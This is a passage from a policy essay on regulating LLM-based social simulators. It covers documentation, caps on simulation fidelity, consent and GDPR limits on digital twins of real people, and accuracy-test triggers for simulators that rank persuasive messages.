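Software can produce some of these records automatically. The program behind *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026) stops a run if too many calls to the model fail, instead of treating the affected agents as having chosen to do nothing. The paper comes with a ledger that traces every reported number to the data behind it. The simulator *SocioVerse2* (2026) labels results in its reports if they come from restricted or synthetic populations.

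### People who won't document anything

A covert operator won't publish a report, and professional codes do little to restrain someone willing to lie. In June 2026, the main association of American pollsters, AAPOR (2026), issued a code of ethics that counts only humans as respondents. According to AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026), the code requires researchers to identify AI-generated cases and discourages them from calling AI-generated data alone a "poll" or "survey". That August, an organisation admitted that it had made up polls as a "short-term social experiment", which at least one news outlet and a political candidate had shared. AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication, but only after the results had spread. News outlets could require a description of a poll's methods before reporting it, although a determined faker could invent that too.

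Detailed documentation can also help imitators. Publishing the full prompt is harmless for the Eastmere leaflets, but could be risky for a simulator of hostile campaigns. Test results could help a manipulator choose the simulator that ranks messages best. Developers can publish the settings and tests but show dangerous prompts only to trusted reviewers, though fewer people can then check those prompts for mistakes.

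Researchers could explain such choices in their ethics statements, but many are too general to affect what anyone releases. *SimSpark* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) recommends the simulator to governments as an aid to "targeted public opinion control measures", then immediately warns that simulated users could spread propaganda on real platforms and calls for "strict regulation". *From Script to Stage* (2025) mentions harmful strategies, but only calls for responsible use and promises interpretable outputs, which would also help a manipulator. The ethics statement in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) covers the pay and privacy of its human annotators but not misuse.

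Three papers are too few to show how common this is, and TeleTwin's builders did withhold their campaign texts and prompts. Their example suggests that a more useful statement would list what was withheld, why, and who can still get it.

### Buyers and funders

As far as public evidence shows, most people who use simulators are researchers, companies and campaigns that operate openly. They have reason to want a report because they can lose money or credibility by trusting a wrong prediction. A company considering Simile's twins, for example, could ask how Simile measured the accuracy it advertises. Luo and colleagues point out that many commercial platforms keep secret how their agents work. A seller that won't reveal its prompts could still let an independent auditor run tests and publish the results.

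Voluntary adoption probably won't be enough. By 2019, 13 years after ODD's introduction, the share of papers using it had grown significantly only in the life sciences. Funders could speed up adoption by holding back the last part of a grant until the report is public, and government agencies could do the same with the final payment to a contractor.

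## Limits on fidelity

Documentation shows people how accurate a simulator is but does not limit its accuracy. A stricter rule would cap accuracy so that nobody could build a simulated audience good enough to rehearse a campaign on. The rule would have to specify which kind of accuracy to cap, because a simulator can match individuals closely and still mispredict the effect of a message.

### What a rule could cap

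The table gives five candidates, with invented numbers.

| What to cap | Example of a rule | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about individuals | No agent may use more than ten facts about a real person | Individual fidelity |
| Resemblance to a named population | No simulated town may match a real one on more than three census variables | Population fidelity |
| Calibration on live platform data | Developers may fit a simulator only to data at least a year old | Collective fidelity |
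| Number of agents | No run may have more than 10,000 agents | Collective fidelity, in part |
| Optimisation of messages | Nobody may compare more than ten versions of a persuasive message on a simulated audience | The use of effect fidelity |

No government or developer appears to have adopted an upper limit on the fidelity of social simulators. The "boundary" in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) refers to minimum criteria that a simulation should meet. Taillandier and colleagues sort uses of language models in social simulation into four tiers based on validity rather than danger.

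Some researchers have accepted narrower limits, which restrict what people do with a simulator, however accurate it is. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, released tools for simulating Turkish survey answers under terms that exclude individual targeting and voter profiling. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) follows the terms of two large surveys, which prohibit investigating particular respondents.

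*SocioVerse2* comes closest to a working cap on individual detail. Its population service holds about 10.1 million real profiles from X and the Chinese platform RedNote. To protect privacy, it gives simulations only demographic tags and statistical profiles, never the original posts. To guard against misuse for misinformation, the project relies on logs, human checkpoints and labels showing where results came from.

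### Four test cases

Suppose a regulator had to apply the five caps to these simulators:

- **Anna's twin:** a campaign builds a twin of Anna, a named voter, from her public posts without asking her.
- **The census town:** an invented town has residents who match a real town's census figures.
- **The platform copy:** a developer reproduces a real social network and fits it to its current users.
- **The agent society:** AI agents trade with each other, and none of them represents a person.

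| Cap | Anna's twin | Census town | Platform copy | Agent society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual detail | Blocks it | No effect | Replaces real accounts with typical ones | Almost no effect |
| Named population | No effect | Blocks it | Blocks it | No effect |
| Live platform data | Blocks it if the posts are recent | No effect | Blocks it | Hinders studies of real agent networks |
| Number of agents | No effect | Shrinks it | Shrinks it | Shrinks it |
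| Message optimisation | Allows the twin but limits its use | Limits the choice of slogans and health leaflets | Limits rehearsal but allows tests of a new feed | No effect |

Only the cap on individual detail stops the campaign from building Anna's twin. Counting facts would be a poor way to set that cap. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) analysed a Pew survey in which four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of respondents, eight answers to other questions singled out 18%, and all twelve together singled out 90%. A sensible cap would therefore count how many people fit the whole description.

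A cap on fidelity would protect Anna more than it would protect the public. Wang and colleagues gave 11 open-weight models eight of a person's survey answers, with and without the person's demographic record. Adding the record brought estimates for the whole population less than one percentage point closer to the truth, and a random census record helped about as much. A campaigner who mostly wants average reactions could replace Anna with someone from the census town and lose very little accuracy, although these estimates were 22 to 51 points off. A cap might reduce a campaigner's accuracy more with some hosted models. For GPT-6.1 Terra, another person's record provided only a third of the improvement that the right one did.

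A cap on how closely a simulation may resemble a named population would cover the census town, but it would also stop useful work. *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (2026) draws its agents' income, education and race from census figures for small areas, so no agent describes a real person, but the cap would still block it. The cap would allow Montelago, the fictional municipality in *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026), whose personas use no real demographic data. Montelago is fine for studying how simulators behave, but a health department can't use it to plan for an actual town.

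For the platform copy, a delay on the data it can use seems more practical than a ban. *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reproduces a real network and compares the simulated course of opinion with the observed one, which works just as well with last year's data. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), a separate calibration layer adjusts the agents' output to match real observations, so a rule for designs like this could cover that layer alone. A one-year delay would hinder campaigners who need to know the current public mood, but it would equally hinder a health agency trying to answer a current rumour, so vetted defenders would need an exception.

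A cap on the number of agents is easy to avoid if the agents never interact, because a campaigner can split one large run into ten small ones and combine the results. The campaigner may not even need agents. Özkan had 40 agents modelled on real Turkish respondents choose how to react in various scenarios, and on average 69% picked the same option. When he asked the model once for the whole population's answers, the most popular option got 36%. In a separate test on three families of models, asking for the whole distribution also matched real survey answers better, although the simulated answers varied too much.

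Population size matters for some forecasts. *SocioVerse2* simulated American consumer confidence by expanding a core of 5,000 households. Increasing the population from 25,000 households to 250,000 cut the average error from 6.10 points to 1.72, but doubling it again cut the error only to 1.70. A low cap on population size would have made this forecast much less accurate, even though it has nothing to do with manipulation.

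Limiting the number of messages addresses the danger most directly, but by the selection formula given earlier, cutting a manipulator's drafts from 100 to ten would reduce the average gain from choosing the best one by only about 40%. The same limit would stop the health department of Eastmere from comparing all 20 of its leaflets. A ban on rehearsing disinformation, like the one Novelli and colleagues propose for parties, would distinguish the manipulator from the health department better than a numerical limit would.

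### Participation as a limit

Luo and colleagues would place limits on when a simulation may inform a consequential decision, "not on the technology itself". They set out three preconditions.

1. **Do not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs.** Records of how such a group behaved are partly a product of past discrimination, so a simulation can match the records and still mislead. Luo and colleagues would give it a significant role in policy only under strict conditions. The group must have helped to produce the calibration data, and the developers must have checked the results against what its members report about their own lives. The developers must also state which differences within the group the model can't capture.
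2. **Do not simulate populations without their participation.** Members should help to choose the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. Later they should see the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest them. Asking for comments on a finished simulation isn't enough.
3. **Do not simulate without accountability.** Besides the named decision-makers and independent validation that belong in a simulator's documentation, people whom a decision harms need a way to challenge it.

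The immigration example shows how much the second precondition could restrict the use of simulations. Immigrants might well help build a simulation meant to improve services but refuse if its purpose were deportation. If the law required their participation, a court could strike down a policy based on a simulation built without them.

But an enforcement agency can use a simulation to plan a raid without citing it. The precondition works best where a decision has a public record, and neither secret operations nor covert influence campaigns have one.

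Participation can also make the simulation more dangerous. Suppose residents explain that families usually move in with relatives after a raid. A model corrected with this information would be better for planning emergency housing, but the next government could use it to find those families. Participants would therefore need control over later uses, including the right to have their contributions deleted.

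It is also unclear who can speak for a divided community, or whether a community could veto a simulation. A veto would be reasonable for immigrants facing deportation but not for a network of professional rumour-mongers whom a health agency wants to study. Luo and colleagues' preconditions are therefore better as limits on official use than as limits on fidelity, which the demands for better validation would, if anything, raise.

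### Consent and data protection

European law already comes close to capping the fidelity of Anna's twin. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, and it defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone, for example by predicting their preferences or behaviour. A twin that predicts Anna's vote fits this definition. The regulation mostly doesn't cover the census town or the agent society, because they contain nobody's personal data. It does cover the platform copy if its agents come from real accounts, even under pseudonyms.

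The GDPR forbids processing data that reveals political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, so a campaign could argue that it may use Anna's posts about politics. That argument is much weaker if the campaign uses the twin to infer her politics from posts about gardening and church. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this ban also covers data from which someone could infer sensitive facts.

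Consent to one use may not cover another. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) argues that agreeing to data collection isn't the same as agreeing to be modelled, and proposes separate consent for collecting the data, building the model, running simulations, acting on the results and sharing them. It calls a model made without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent a "shadow twin". The models in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* come close to that definition, since the people whose public posts they imitate never gave explicit consent.

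People may also change their minds after consenting. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), on the ethics of recreating Holocaust witnesses, asks whether people can revoke consent. The answer depends partly on how the developer built the twin. Stanford can delete a transcript from its server, but removing Anna's influence from a model fine-tuned on her posts is much harder.

The GDPR has gaps here too. Its rules on automated decisions apply when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and choosing a slogan after testing it on Anna's twin probably doesn't. Bonagiri and colleagues also point out that an institution can claim to model only a type of person, such as "workers like Maya", and then treat the result as evidence about Maya. The EU's political advertising rules close part of the gap. They ban profiling that uses data on political opinions or ethnic origin,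 according to the European Parliament's *Greater transparency in paid political advertising*. But this ban, like the other limits on targeting, doesn't cover testing a message beforehand.

European protection may also weaken. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that would let companies develop and run AI systems on personal data without asking for consent, by citing a "legitimate interest". Many companies already rely on this justification, but its legal status has been disputed (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The change isn't law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Citing a legitimate interest wouldn't by itself lift the separate restriction on using data about political opinions.

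The GDPR also requires organisations to use only the personal data they need for their purpose. Wang and colleagues show how a survey organisation could test how much it needs. It would take questions that people have already answered and run the simulation without their records, with their records and with other people's. It would then choose the version that discloses the least while still being accurate enough for its purpose. This is more sensible than setting a fixed limit on the number of facts, because the data needed depends on the purpose. Adding the demographic record barely improved the population estimates, but the models reproduced 42% of the real differences between groups with it, compared with 23% without it.

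### Objections to caps

A cap on fidelity would be awkward to enforce. Suppose a rule required a simulated town's answers to differ from the real town's by at least ten percentage points. The developer would have to poll the real town to prove compliance, and anyone with the poll results could use them to correct the simulator. The capped simulator could also remain useful to a manipulator, since it may be wrong about people's opinions and still predict the effect of every leaflet the manipulator might distribute.

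Caps on inputs, such as facts or agents, avoid this problem but become weaker as general models improve. Switching to a newer model was enough to make the Stanford twins more accurate. Wang and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of five families, and the larger one always reproduced more of the real differences between groups, by 6 to 18 points. Holding accuracy steady would require tightening the cap every year or restricting the models themselves, and a campaigner running an open-weight model in private could ignore both rules.

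Low fidelity would also mislead people with good intentions. In the Pew survey, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income. Seven of the 11 models wrongly predicted that atheists would be more likely to say this, even when given each person's religion. Withholding religion made such comparisons less accurate. A manipulator can be misled too, but wastes only a few posts if a rumour fails to spread, whereas a government may base a pension reform on a mistaken view of a religious minority.

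These objections are weaker against a cap that applies only to detail about individuals. Such a cap would hinder alignment research little, because most of that work studies agents that stand for AI systems, and simulated users mainly need realistic conversation. A developer testing whether an assistant negotiates as its owner would want needs that owner's data, but can ask for it. The cap would mostly affect social scientists who compare groups, and consent or an approved research exemption could cover much of their work. A ban on detailed twins of private individuals without their consent therefore looks justified now, mainly to protect the people being copied.

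### A trigger in place of a cap

Regulators could wait to impose new restrictions on an audience simulator until tests show that its effect fidelity passes a threshold. Its developer would then have to check who its customers are, log what they test and keep the most useful components private. Health agencies could continue to use it.

AI companies have used similar triggers for models that persuade people directly. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, set risk levels for persuasion, but the company dropped that category in 2025 and chose to handle persuasion through its usage policies. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework the same year. Predicting which message will persuade people is a different ability from persuading them, so a simulator would need its own test.

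The test should measure how well the simulator ranks similar messages, using experiments with unpublished results. Suppose the threshold is a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and true effects. Regulators can only estimate the true effects from samples of people, and those estimates are noisy. In the earlier example, with 1,000 people per message, even a perfect simulator's predictions would have a correlation of only 0.53 with the estimates. A simulator whose true correlation was 0.5 would score about 0.27, which is below the threshold, and so appear safe. With 10,000 people per message, the perfect simulator would score 0.89.

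A simulator's score is also less certain when it is tested on fewer messages. If a simulator scores 0.5 on 30 messages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. With 200 messages, it runs from 0.39 to 0.60. Showing each of 200 messages to 10,000 people would cost $5 million at $2.50 per response. Regulators could save most of that by using unpublished results from companies that already test advertisements and correcting for their smaller samples.

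A developer might submit a weakened version of the simulator, or a customer might fine-tune it after it passes the test. The test should therefore include fine-tuning on a few experiments, and developers should repeat the test whenever they change the underlying model. Testing with harmless messages would also leave some doubt about how well the simulator ranks lies.

Bonagiri and colleagues would make the capacity to intervene in people's lives a trigger regardless of accuracy. This suits Anna's twin, whose use can wrong her even if it predicts her badly. For simulated populations, the two triggers could be combined. Any service that ranks persuasive messages for paying customers would have to keep logs, and only those that passed the accuracy test would also have to restrict access.

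Timing is the main weakness of a trigger. If a developer publishes a simulator that falls just short of the threshold, someone else can substitute a better model a year later, when the simulator is already public and can no longer be restricted. Regulators would have to set the threshold some way below the level that worries them, and test simulators with the best model available before release.
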